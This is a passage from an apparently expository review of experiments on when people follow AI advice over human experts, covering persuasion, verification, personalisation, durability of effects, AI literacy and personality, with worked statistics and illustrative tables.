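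Participants rated the doctor but didn't choose a treatment, so the experiment can't show whether they would have sided with CareBot. The "doctor" was also software, which kept the experience consistent across participants, but the result may not hold for a doctor they know. The experiment does show that an AI can cast doubt on a recommendation with a single disagreement, whereas the flood-budget assistant had a whole conversation to do so.

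Pal and colleagues gave 804 people opposite investment recommendations from an algorithm and a human expert, and asked about their intentions. People intended more strongly to follow the algorithm if they had a favourable attitude to algorithms, and the expert if they had a favourable attitude to human experts. On this evidence, people don't prefer either source in general, and their intentions depend on the attitudes they already hold.

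The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so other differences between the groups could explain the result. People who were more willing to take risks also reported a stronger intention to follow the recommendation from either source, even though the two recommendations contradicted each other. Their answers may partly reflect a general readiness to act. Making participants choose between the two recommendations would have been more informative.

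### What people do when advice costs money

Some of the best evidence against the view that people still side with human experts comes from experiments in which people pay for advice. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), participants looked at a graph of a company's share price over a year and forecast the price 30 days later. After making ten forecasts, they could buy advice and revise them. The advice came from a machine-learning algorithm, certified financial analysts or students.

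A perfect forecast earned 20 points, and each percentage point of error reduced the score by one point. If the true price is 100, a forecast of 112 earns 8 points. If advice lowers the forecast to 107, it earns 13, so the advice was worth 5 points.

To measure how much participants valued the advice, the researchers asked each of them the most they would pay for it, from 0 to 10 points. A computer then drew a random price for each forecast. Someone who had named 4 points would buy the advice if the price was 2.5, but would not receive it if the price was 6. Participants gained nothing by naming more or less than they thought the advice was worth, because their answer affected only whether they bought it, not the price.

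Participants offered the most for the algorithm's advice and the least for the students'. Once they had bought advice, they relied on the algorithm as heavily as on the analysts. The algorithm's forecasts were the worst of the three, and its advice cost participants more than it gained them. In a second experiment, participants kept overpaying after repeated, detailed feedback on how much the advice had helped. Describing the algorithm and the analysts in more detail did not significantly raise what people would pay, so the result doesn't seem to depend on an impressive description.

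This is hard to reconcile with a general preference for human experts, since people spent money they could have kept. But each participant in the first experiment could buy from only one source and didn't know about the others, so nobody turned down an analyst to hire the algorithm. The analysts also never said that the algorithm was wrong.

*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) gives a less clear result. Participants estimated how much of a news article a human had written and how much a language model had written, and could revise their estimates after advice from ChatGPT, fellow students or linguists. They relied more on ChatGPT and on linguists than on fellow students. Whether they preferred linguists to ChatGPT depends on which ChatGPT group we use for the comparison.

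The linguists appeared only in a later round of the experiment. Participants gave the linguists' advice less weight than first-round participants had given ChatGPT's, but more than other participants in the later round gave ChatGPT's. Fu and Hanaki think beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI-written text may have changed between the rounds. If so, the fairer comparison is within the later round, where the linguists' advice got more weight.

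Research with bank customers also partly supports the human-expert view. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from an AI alone with advice from a human banker and an AI working together. According to Hanaki and colleagues' summary, customers were more likely to follow the joint advice, particularly for risky investments. Customers have most to lose on risky investments, so this fits the idea that people want a human when a decision matters to them. However, because the banker and the AI gave their advice jointly, customers never had to choose between them.

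Other evidence from finance is mixed. Hanaki and colleagues cite work by Holzmeister and colleagues in which clients most preferred to hand their investment decisions to an algorithm, then to experts whose pay depended on the client's results, and last to experts paid a fixed fee. This order suggests people's trust in a human expert depends on what they think the expert stands to gain. Hanaki and colleagues also cite Germann and Merkle, whose participants cared about returns and had no strong preference between human fund managers and algorithms. In the fund experiment described in the previous section, Greubel and colleagues found that human advisers with a financial incentive steered investors' choices significantly less than a chatbot did.

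### Why the findings diverge

Many of these experiments describe an adviser in a sentence or two, so participants have almost nothing to judge it by except an informative label such as "radiologist" or "certified analyst". In a live conversation, they also learn how the adviser argues, how much it knows and whether it answers their questions. Someone can think experts are generally more reliable and still find a particular chatbot's answers convincing.

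Giving people identical advice and changing only the label isolates their beliefs about the source, but it removes most of the differences between human and AI advisers. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) presents data from an earlier experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people revised their beliefs in much the same way whether the advice was labeled "human" or "AI". Few experts reason as a chatbot does, at the same length and in the same tone, and the paper points out that a human adviser picked because their advice matches an AI's is not typical.

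A human can also influence people for reasons unrelated to expertise. *Employees adhere less to advice on moral behavior from artificial intelligence supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) reports six scenario experiments with 1,642 people. Participants were less inclined to follow moral advice from an AI supervisor than from a human one because they worried less about being judged by it. The same worry may keep people following a doctor they see in person, but it gives them little reason to follow experts they know only through a written report. In the flood-budget experiment, for example, participants never had to tell an engineer that they had rejected the budget.

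Ratings can also differ from choices that cost people money. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told those who had an adviser whether it was a chatbot or a person.

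People rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human adviser, by 0.92 standard deviations, and its advice as more convincing. But the amounts they planned to give did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, had found a preference for humans that appeared only when people had to decide.

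One explanation is that the chatbots and humans gave similar advice. When they suggested an amount, the chatbots' average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90, so even a person who trusted the chatbot completely had no reason to give a different sum. The human advisers were also ordinary participants, and only 64% of the people who talked to one believed they had. The experiment gives good reason not to infer people's decisions from their trust ratings, but it does not test well which adviser they would follow if the two disagreed.

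The order in which people hear the two sides may matter most for the flood budget. In the radiology experiment, both recommendations appeared in the same record, and about a quarter of those who would have followed the radiologist sided with the AI. In Harborview, where the chatbot spoke last, more than half of the approvers stopped siding with the experts. The two experiments also differ in subject, country, stakes and amount of argument, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of speaking last. Still, a figure from one set-up is a poor prediction for the other.

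### Swapping the roles

Comparing the two sources in an open disagreement, with no built-in advantage for either, would settle the matter. Participants would talk to a human expert and an AI about the same budget, one after the other, for the same length of time. Researchers would randomly assign which source argued for the budget, which argued against it, and which spoke last. Participants would know which source was human and which was the AI, and would make a decision after each conversation.

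The share who finally side with the expert would then distinguish loyalty to experts from the advantage of the last word. These invented results show how:

| | Sided with the expert when the expert spoke last | Sided with the expert when the AI spoke last |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last word matters | 65% | 35% |
| Only loyalty to experts matters | 70% | 70% |
| Both matter | 80% | 50% |

The average across a row measures the preference for experts, and the gap between the two columns measures the effect of speaking last. In the first row the average is 50%, so people have no preference between the sources. In the last row it is 65%, so people prefer experts, but an experiment in which the AI always spoke last would show an even split. Each source would argue for the budget half the time, so people who disliked the budget would not distort the average.

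This kind of experiment needs fewer people than one meant to detect a small difference between two labels. If people sided with experts 55% of the time, about 800 participants in total would give an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split. It would be harder to find enough experts, since each would have to hold hundreds of conversations or share them with colleagues.

Real stakes would make the result more convincing. Researchers could fund an actual project and let one participant's decision, drawn at random, determine how the money is split between flood protection and another local service. They could also run a second version in which both sources read from the same scripts. If people sided with the expert in the scripted version but not in the live one, that would mean they prefer experts as a source and the AI overcomes that preference through the way it argues.

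## Whether the effect holds under other conditions and over time

The people who rejected the flood budget could not look anything up or ask anyone else, and they gave their final answer minutes after the conversation. Outside the laboratory, someone can search the web, get a second opinion or wait a month before acting. Researchers have tested these differences separately, though mostly in tasks where no expert disagreed with the AI.

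### When people can check the answer

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), by the same team as the flood-budget experiment, tested whether access to the web keeps people from following a chatbot's mistakes. Its 199 participants answered six factual questions with four possible answers each. Every question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could ask the chatbot more, click a button that opened Google's results, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

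The researchers picked questions on which sources conflict. One was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer is bottlenose dolphins, but a later study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many websites wrongly treat it as the first. The chatbot gave dolphins as the answer to some participants and elephants to others.

Access to the web did not stop people from following the chatbot's wrong answers. The odds of a correct answer were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. For a typical participant and question, the researchers' statistical model implies about 70% accuracy when the chatbot was right and 23% when it was wrong, compared with 25% from guessing among four options.

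Those figures don't show how many of the errors the chatbot caused, because the experiment had no group without a chatbot. The researchers also gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from search results, so someone who ignored the chatbot and searched instead could easily make the same mistake. That may be one reason people who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate.

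Whether people checked depended mostly on who they were. Eighty-two participants visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, 63 never did, and only 54 did so for some questions but not others. Participants were no more likely to visit such a site when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

People checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but they were poor at judging which questions were. Those who thought a question was hard rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers and more of its right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower.

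Yazan and colleagues found that participants who consulted other AI tools, such as a second chatbot or an AI search summary, were more accurate. But individual participants were no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more than they usually did, so people who consult several AI tools may simply be better at such questions. This casts doubt on the paper's suggestion that people use other AI tools to verify answers.

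About half the participants used a warm chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, and the rest used a neutral one. In the researchers' model, a typical participant agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers about 53% of the time and with the neutral chatbot's about 35% of the time (p = .030). Accuracy was not significantly lower with the warm chatbot, perhaps because some people who rejected the neutral chatbot's wrong answer chose another wrong one.

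The estimated effect of warmth was almost as large when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong (0.66 against 0.72 on the model's scale), although the researchers emphasise the effect when it was wrong. The effect when it was right narrowly missed significance (p = .057). Warmth may therefore make people slightly more inclined to agree with a chatbot in general, but this is uncertain because the effect was not significant across all answers together.

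In the flood-budget experiment, warmth made no detectable difference to decisions. Yazan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that warmth may matter mainly when people are uncertain, and that participants may not have worried much about a wrong decision in an invented city.

Most potential participants in the fact-checking experiment also dropped out when they were asked to install the browser extension. Those who agreed to let researchers track their browsing may check answers more or less often than other people do.

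### When people decide before they see the advice

Some designers have proposed asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they think for themselves. In an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, this reduced over-reliance on the AI.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite. They recruited 300 people, of whom 298 finished, and asked them to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants read the records of 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI system also predicted each outcome and got 11 of 15 right. About half the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the rest saw it only after recording their own.

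Deciding first raised the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 58% (p = .001). Whether the AI explained its predictions by pointing to three facts in the student's record made no significant difference. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a first choice were more open to the AI's suggestion.

Everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, so the result could depend on those cases. It is good evidence that deciding first does not reliably prevent over-reliance, but weaker evidence that deciding first generally makes it worse.

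If deciding first makes people easier to sway, experiments that measure switch rates, possibly including the flood-budget one, overstate how often people follow an AI in ordinary life. The problem is probably smaller when an expert is involved, because someone who has accepted a doctor's prescription has already decided before opening a chatbot.

Participants who decided first changed their answer in 35% of the cases where the AI disagreed, well below the 57% in the flood-budget experiment. Those who decided first could judge from the students' records, and the AI gave them at most a short explanation. The flood-budget participants had only the experts' opinion to go on, and then had a whole conversation with an AI that argued against it.

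### When people get a second opinion

A second adviser might help someone notice that the first one is wrong. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested this in three experiments where people judged, with help from an AI model, whether a film review was positive or negative.

In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's judgement of every review. They followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones, especially when that person often disagreed with the AI. Their accuracy did not change significantly. They took longer to decide and were more confident in their correct decisions.

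The two effects can cancel out. Suppose the AI judges 80 out of 100 reviews correctly, and a second opinion leads people to reject 4 more of the AI's 20 wrong answers. Over-reliance falls by 20 percentage points. If people also reject 4 more of the AI's 80 right answers, under-reliance rises by only 5 points, but accuracy does not change.

The second experiment, with 516 people, varied whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI model. The results were similar in both cases, so participants seem to have responded to the disagreement itself. This fits the earlier evidence that labels alone often matter little.

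In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Lu and colleagues hoped that people would mostly ask when the AI was wrong. Participants who asked at least once showed less over-reliance than similar participants who had no second opinions, without more under-reliance, but only when the second adviser agreed with the AI fairly often. People who choose to ask may still differ in ways the comparison missed, such as how carefully they read the reviews.

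Second opinions can also strengthen an AI's influence. In *More Isn't Always Better*, most people who had disagreed with several AI systems switched when the systems all agreed. The homeowner who asks a second chatbot about his wall may get the plaster theory twice and become surer of it, especially if both chatbots learned from the same websites.

### When the AI knows something about the user

Three groups of researchers published apparently conflicting results in 2025 on whether an AI persuades better when it has information about the person. Yazan and colleagues describe two of these results in the flood-budget paper. Salvi and colleagues found that a personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans on political topics. Lin and colleagues ran three experiments with chatbots that used participants' political preferences, and personalisation was the most effective strategy in a later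 analysis. Lin and colleagues then added a group with unpersonalised answers in a fourth experiment and found no significant difference.

The third and largest project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. In some conversations, the researchers gave the AI model the participant's opinion and their reasons for it. In others, they used a model trained on personal data such as age, gender and party. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points, about five times as much as personalisation.

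The results conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Salvi and colleagues compared a personalised AI with people, so their result includes any advantage the AI would have had without the personal information. Lin and colleagues' first three experiments had no unpersonalised group. Yazan and colleagues point out the same problem in a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues on conspiracy theories, where the AI personalised every persuasive conversation.

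Sample size explains more of the difference between these results. If people's attitude changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 points. Lin and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that small. Yazan and colleagues describe personalisation in the largest project as "ineffective", which is slightly too strong because the interval for its effect excludes zero.

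Other kinds of personal information might matter more. Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring a message to someone's demographics should not help if those demographics matter little to that person. They recommend using deeper characteristics, such as personality or moral values. Hackenburg and colleagues did not use personality data, so their result doesn't rule out a larger effect from tailoring to personality.

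All of these studies measured attitudes. The clearest positive result on what people do comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had people talk to GPT-4o about a health, career or relationship problem. Later, 77.7% reported following its advice when the model had their personal details, compared with 73.6% when it did not.

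In that experiment, the model could tailor the advice itself, for example by suggesting exercise that suits someone who works nights. In the flood-budget experiment, tailoring changed only the framing and made no detectable difference to decisions. Yazan and colleagues cite two other studies with a similar contrast. In one, explanations built around people's own criteria raised agreement with an AI in two of three tasks. In the other, people relied less on an AI that imitated their way of speaking.

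Personalisation also doesn't seem to make people more likely to accept obviously bad suggestions. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version remembered previous conversations, another had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. At the end, participants had to list unusual uses for a household object, and the AI offered ideas. They believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible uses. All three groups accepted similar numbers of impossible ideas.

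The group whose chatbot had a memory accepted more of the plausible ideas, but this result came from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues also found that both personalised groups reported being less willing to take the chatbot's advice after the first day. One of the two chatbots had nothing in its memory yet at that point, so the instructions to personalise its answers may have been enough to put people off.

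### A month later

Half the participants in the flood-budget experiment finished the study, including the questionnaires, in about 12 minutes, so we don't know whether they would have made the same decision the next day.

Some of the persuasion probably lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their first experiment after one month and found that 36 to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Political opinions may revert faster because people keep hearing the other side, while few people hear new arguments for their conspiracy theory after a detailed rebuttal. Neither experiment tested that explanation.

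How long the effect lasts could also help explain why people switch. Yazan and colleagues discuss the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from the 1980s, which predicts that a change of mind lasts when people have thought the arguments through and fades when they have responded to superficial cues such as a confident tone. Under this theory, if most of the people who rejected the flood budget still rejected it a month later, that would suggest the arguments had convinced them. If they soon returned to the experts' side, it would be more likely that they had deferred to the AI, though people also forget good arguments.

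Even partial fading could be enough to bring someone back to the experts' side. Take the participant from the earlier example, who approves the budget whenever her confidence in the experts is at least 57, and whose confidence fell from 60 to 53. If 40% of that drop remained after a month, her confidence would be:

60 − 0.40 × 7 = 57.2

She would approve the budget again, but by then the city might have spent the money on something else. For decisions that people make once and can't easily undo, the first few minutes after a conversation may matter more than the following month. A lasting change of mind matters more for someone who takes medication every day, because they can reconsider each morning.

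### Whether people act on the advice

Luettgau and colleagues asked people what they did later, as well as what they thought. They studied a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents, about 95% of whom returned two to three weeks after a single 20-minute conversation with an AI. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% in a comparison group that had talked about hobbies.

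The researchers found no clear difference in how often people followed high-stakes and low-stakes advice, using AI models to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. Even among participants with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

These percentages don't show how often people switched, because Luettgau and colleagues had no comparison group without advice. Someone who discussed her health may have already planned to walk more before the chatbot suggested it. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and some may have said they followed the advice because that seemed the expected answer. The hobby group received AI advice too, so the 16-point gap shows that people were more likely to report following advice about personal problems than about hobbies, and doesn't measure the AI's total influence.

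The advice was also mostly sound. A filter replaced potentially harmful messages before participants saw them, and a later review found only 0.09% of the model's messages potentially harmful. The experiment therefore shows that people follow an AI's suggestions in their own lives for weeks, but not that they would follow bad ones. Following the advice also brought no particular benefit, since people who had discussed personal problems felt no better two to three weeks later than those who had chatted about hobbies.

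None of these follow-ups tracked people who had dropped an expert's recommendation. Hackenburg and colleagues measured political opinions, and Luettgau and colleagues' participants had no expert advising them to do something else. Even taken together, these studies don't show that three quarters of those who rejected the flood budget would have acted on that decision, or that about 40% would have stayed persuaded.

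### Using an AI adviser every day

Many people consult the same chatbot repeatedly, which a single conversation can't reproduce. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day experiment, participants became steadily more willing to take the chatbot's advice and rated it as increasingly competent and useful, both with and without personalisation. The change was small. Willingness to take advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations a day, or roughly a third of a standard deviation from the first day to the last.

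Participants also rated how comfortable they would be asking other people for advice, before the first conversation and after the last. Comfort with asking friends, acquaintances and subject-matter experts fell in two of the three groups. In the third group, whose chatbot had a profile of each user from a questionnaire, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with such a profile feels more like a machine and is therefore a poorer substitute for a person, but they didn't test this.

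If that fall is real, regular use could lead some people not to ask an expert at all, so they would never have an expert recommendation to weigh against the AI's. The evidence for it is still limited. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the decline might have come from answering the same questions twice or from spending a week thinking about difficult relationships. People may also feel differently about asking a counsellor about a marriage than about asking a surveyor about a wall.

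## Which people follow the AI: AI literacy, agreeableness and trust

The assistant's style had no detectable effect on decisions in the flood-budget experiment, so Yazan and colleagues also looked at differences between the participants. People were more likely to reject the budget if they reported more familiarity with AI terms, were less agreeable, or believed the assistant was honest and unbiased.

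### What predicted rejecting the budget

The researchers fitted one statistical model to the final decisions of all 407 participants. They estimated how much each characteristic changed the chance of rejecting the budget, with the other characteristics, the first decision and the version of the assistant held constant. The last column below converts their estimates into probabilities for someone who would otherwise have a 57% chance of switching, the overall rate among initial approvers.

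| Characteristic | Coefficient (β) | p | Chance of switching with one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent trust | .209 | .040 | 64% |
| AI literacy (self-reported) | .176 | .008 | 66% |
| Agreeableness | −.142 | .032 | 50% |
| Emotional trust | .114 | .243 | 60% |
| Neuroticism | −.105 | .113 | 52% |
| Frequency of chatbot use | −.091 | .188 | 54% |
| Extraversion | −.077 | .224 | 54% |
| Openness | .042 | .506 | 59% |
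| Conscientiousness | .028 | .662 | 59% |

The coefficient β is the change, in standard deviations, in a person's inclination to reject the budget when the characteristic rises by one standard deviation. Only the coefficients in the first three rows are statistically significant.

The probabilities come from a second set of coefficients, which are per point on each scale. The model is a probit, which places each person on a hidden scale of inclination and uses the bell curve to turn that position into a probability. A 57% chance corresponds to 0.176 on the hidden scale. One more point of literacy adds 0.230, and one more point of agreeableness subtracts 0.186:

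- literacy: 0.176 + 0.230 = 0.406, or a 66% chance
- agreeableness: 0.176 − 0.186 = −0.010, or a 50% chance

One point is slightly more than one standard deviation on the five-point literacy and personality scales, but only about three quarters of a standard deviation on the seven-point scale for competent trust. This is why competent trust has the largest β but a smaller effect per point than literacy.

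All three estimates are imprecise. With one more point of literacy, the 95% interval for the chance of switching is 59% to 72%. The interval is 43% to 56% for agreeableness and 57% to 70% for competent trust, so the true effects of these two could be close to zero.

Yazan and colleagues also tested many predictors without correcting for the number of tests. If none of the effects were real, the chance of at least one significant result in nine tests would be about 37%. The usual strict correction divides the 5% threshold by nine, giving 0.0056, and even the literacy result (p = .008) misses that. But the chance of getting three significant results with no real effects would be less than 1% if the tests were independent. At least one of the three effects is probably real, but the data can't show which.

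The model also includes the 116 people who had already rejected the budget and so couldn't switch to the assistant's side. The researchers adjusted for the first decision, but they assumed that each characteristic has the same effect in both groups. Analyzing only the 291 people who initially approved the budget would show more directly who switches.

### Trusting the assistant more but following it less

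More agreeable participants trusted the assistant more but were less likely to follow it. Each extra point of agreeableness was associated with about 0.2 more points of both kinds of trust. Participants with higher AI literacy followed the assistant more, even though each extra point of literacy was associated with 0.2 fewer points of competent trust.

This is possible because the coefficients in the table are direct effects, which compare people who gave the same trust ratings. An agreeable person is less likely to reject the budget than a disagreeable person who trusts the assistant equally. But agreeable people usually trust it more, which pushes them the other way. Adding the effects that run through competent and emotional trust gives the total:

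- agreeableness: −0.186 + (0.213 × 0.178) + (0.222 × 0.082) = −0.130
- literacy: 0.230 − (0.207 × 0.178) − (0.162 × 0.082) = 0.180

One more point of agreeableness then lowers a 57% chance of switching to 52% rather than 50%, and one more point of literacy raises the same 57% to 64% rather than 66%. If these total effects are about as imprecise as the direct effects, the effect of literacy is borderline significant and the effect of agreeableness is not significant.

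The total effects are a better guide to which people follow an AI than the direct effects, because the direct effects compare people with the same level of trust, and in ordinary life people's trust differs. The total effects also don't depend on participants' ratings of the assistant. Participants gave those ratings after their final decision, and someone who has just taken the assistant's side may rate it as more honest for that reason.

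Suppose this happens, and two participants both give the assistant 5 out of 7 for honesty, but only one of them knows a lot about AI. People who know a lot about AI tend to be more sceptical, so something has probably raised her rating, possibly the fact that she followed the assistant. Among people with equal ratings, AI literacy would then seem more closely tied to following the AI than it really is.

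### What familiarity with AI terms measures

To measure AI literacy, Yazan and colleagues asked participants to rate their familiarity with seven terms, including "hallucination", "token" and "transformer", from 1 (none) to 5 (full). Participants did not have to explain the terms. The average rating was 2.26, so the result mostly concerns the difference between people with little familiarity and people with some.

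*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) used tests with right and wrong answers in most of its seven studies, and its results seem to show the opposite. Students who scored lower were more willing to use AI for their assignments. In another study, people with lower scores reported using AI more over the previous six months. But in the researchers' four surveys, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more.

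Tully and colleagues' proposed explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. A program can predict whether a joke is funny by matching patterns, but someone who doesn't know this may think it has a sense of humour and be impressed. People with higher AI literacy scores were less often impressed in this way, even though they thought AI was more capable and more ethical, and feared it less.

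But the link reversed for tasks that did not seem to need human qualities, such as those that call for logic or calculation. For these, people with higher scores were more receptive to AI. Judging whether experts have exaggerated flood risks is arguably closer to such a task than to telling jokes, so the flood-budget result may fit this research better than it first seems. The comparison is loose, though, because being willing to use AI is different from siding with it against an expert.

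Self-reported and tested literacy could also predict opposite behavior among the same people. Yazan and colleagues suggest that their scale partly reflects confidence, and cite *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* by Fernandes and colleagues (2026) as evidence that people with higher AI literacy can misjudge their own performance with AI. A confident person may feel able to judge the assistant's arguments herself and so be quicker to overrule the experts.

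The following invented figures show how this could work. Suppose that confidence makes people more likely to switch and real knowledge makes them less likely to, and that confident people report high familiarity whatever they know:

| | Reports high familiarity | Reports low familiarity | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| High test score | 60 of 100 switch | 40 of 100 switch | 50% |
| Low test score | 70 of 100 switch | 50 of 100 switch | 60% |
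| Both together | 65% | 45% | |

Among these 400 people, those with higher AI literacy would appear to follow the AI less if a test measured their literacy, but more if they rated it themselves.

Some evidence suggests that the familiarity scale measures more than confidence. The researchers adapted it from a measure of web skills. In that earlier work, familiarity with terms predicted people's online performance better than their overall rating of their own ability did. Literate participants may also have followed the assistant strategically, as Yazan and colleagues suggest, without thinking highly of it. Competent trust doesn't cover ability, so a participant could give low trust ratings and still think the assistant had analysed the budget well.

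Age may also explain part of the literacy effect. Younger participants reported higher literacy in the same team's fact-checking experiment, and younger people may be more willing to side with a chatbot for other reasons. The researchers did not adjust for age in the flood-budget model.

### Literacy when the AI is wrong

Unlike the flood-budget experiment, the fact-checking experiment gave participants clear mistakes to spot. Yazan and colleagues measured AI literacy in it with a very similar seven-item scale. When the chatbot was wrong, participants with higher self-reported literacy were more likely to find the right answer (p = .012). For someone with a 23% chance of answering correctly, a one-standard-deviation rise in literacy implies a chance of about 31%. When the chatbot was right, literacy made no significant difference.

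However, AI-literate participants were not significantly less likely to choose the chatbot's wrong answer or more likely to check other sources. Accuracy and agreement with the chatbot can differ because people who reject its answer may choose another wrong one. The researchers suggest that AI literacy affects how well people judge what they read. Alternatively, people who know AI terms may be better educated, which the model did not adjust for, or better at quizzes.

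Higher AI literacy was still associated with greater accuracy after the researchers adjusted for how confident participants were in each answer. This makes it harder to dismiss the literacy scale as just a measure of confidence.

Self-reported AI literacy gave much less protection in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education* (Pitts, Rani and Mildort, 2026). In the study, 432 students in computing courses predicted the output of 14 short pieces of Python code. An AI assistant recommended an answer for each, and six of its recommendations were deliberately wrong. Students' final answers matched the wrong recommendations 86% of the time, although some would have made the same mistakes alone. Students who rated their understanding of AI more highly were no better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice (a correlation of 0.03).

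The link between AI literacy and appropriate reliance varied with how much students trusted the assistant. Among students whose trust was one standard deviation below average, those with high literacy (one standard deviation above average) relied on the AI appropriately about 4 percentage points more often than those with low literacy. Among students with high trust, there was almost no difference. Knowing how AI fails may help only people who are already suspicious enough to apply that knowledge, though the 4-point gap is small.

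If researchers give people mostly good advice, AI literacy can look like a cause of reliance. In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues describe earlier work in which people who had read about AI delegated decisions to it 14 percentage points more often. Delegating was sensible because the AI improved their results on average. To see whether AI-literate people follow AI advice indiscriminately, researchers also have to include bad advice.

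Leffrang and colleagues planned an experiment with programmers. They expected those with higher AI literacy to follow bad advice less often and to be more willing to accept good advice on the next task. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* gives the example of an AI that writes code for a data file it cannot see, so it has to guess the column names and may get them wrong. A programmer who understands this will blame the missing information, while one who doesn't may decide that the AI is generally poor and ignore its next suggestion.

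OwnYourAI's *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, a vendor's summary of the finished experiment, reports that among 542 US programmers, those with higher AI literacy relied less on the AI's advice, especially when it was flawed. This fits the fact-checking result better than the flood-budget one, because programmers can often see for themselves why code won't work, while people judging a flood-risk estimate can't check it that way.

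Teaching people about AI tests the effect of AI literacy better than comparing people whose literacy already differs, but the results conflict. Puppart and Aru (2025) gave high school students a short lesson and reported that it did not reduce their over-reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, students who had the lesson rejected more of the correct recommendations. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), by contrast, reports that a lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. It is probably easier to make students more suspicious of AI than to teach them which recommendations to doubt.

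To settle the matter, a study would measure AI literacy with both a test and a self-reported familiarity scale before participants used the assistant. Researchers could include invented terms in the scale to identify overconfident people who claim to know them. The assistant would then argue against experts on questions with known answers and be right half the time. If literacy helps people judge advice, those with high test scores should switch more often when the assistant is right and less often when it is wrong. If the familiarity scale mainly measures confidence, people who score high on it should switch more often in both cases. Randomly assigning some participants to an AI lesson beforehand would show whether knowledge itself causes the difference.

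### Agreeableness and other personality traits

The agreeableness score is based on how well participants said two statements described them. Rating themselves as "generally trusting" raised the score, and saying they tend to find fault with others lowered it. Two statements can't cover a trait that also includes kindness and cooperation, and such a short scale makes a real effect harder to detect.

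The first item also makes it less surprising that people who call themselves trusting gave the assistant higher trust ratings, since the two measures are close to the same thing. This finding agrees with the research in Riedl's 2022 review, *Is trust in artificial intelligence systems related to user personality?* The studies it covers, most of which predate today's chatbots, linked agreeableness to more trust in AI and gave mixed results for conscientiousness. In the flood-budget experiment, conscientious participants also trusted the assistant more, but were not significantly more likely to follow it.

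It is harder to explain why agreeable participants would follow the assistant less. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these participants anchored their preference to the experts' opinion. More specifically, people who are slow to find fault with others, which the second item measures, may be reluctant to accept that the experts had exaggerated. Trusting people may also have trusted the experts, whose opinion came first.

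Agreeableness did not detectably predict how far participants' confidence in the experts fell (p = .803), and neither did any other personality trait. If agreeable people were loyal to the experts, their confidence should have fallen less than other people's. They may just have disliked reversing a decision, in which case they would have been equally slow to move towards the experts if the experts had spoken second.

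The researchers also had no particular reason to expect agreeableness to matter. They included personality as a control, citing earlier evidence that extraversion, openness and conscientiousness predict persuasion, but none of those three predicted either outcome. The significant result for agreeableness (p = .032) is little more than a reason to run another experiment.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that future researchers look beyond the Big Five to traits such as need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. In the Python experiment, Pitts and colleagues found almost no correlation between need for cognition and appropriate reliance (0.04), although people who enjoy effortful thinking might be expected to examine an AI's advice more closely. As with AI literacy, higher need for cognition was associated with better judgement only among students who did not trust the assistant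 much.

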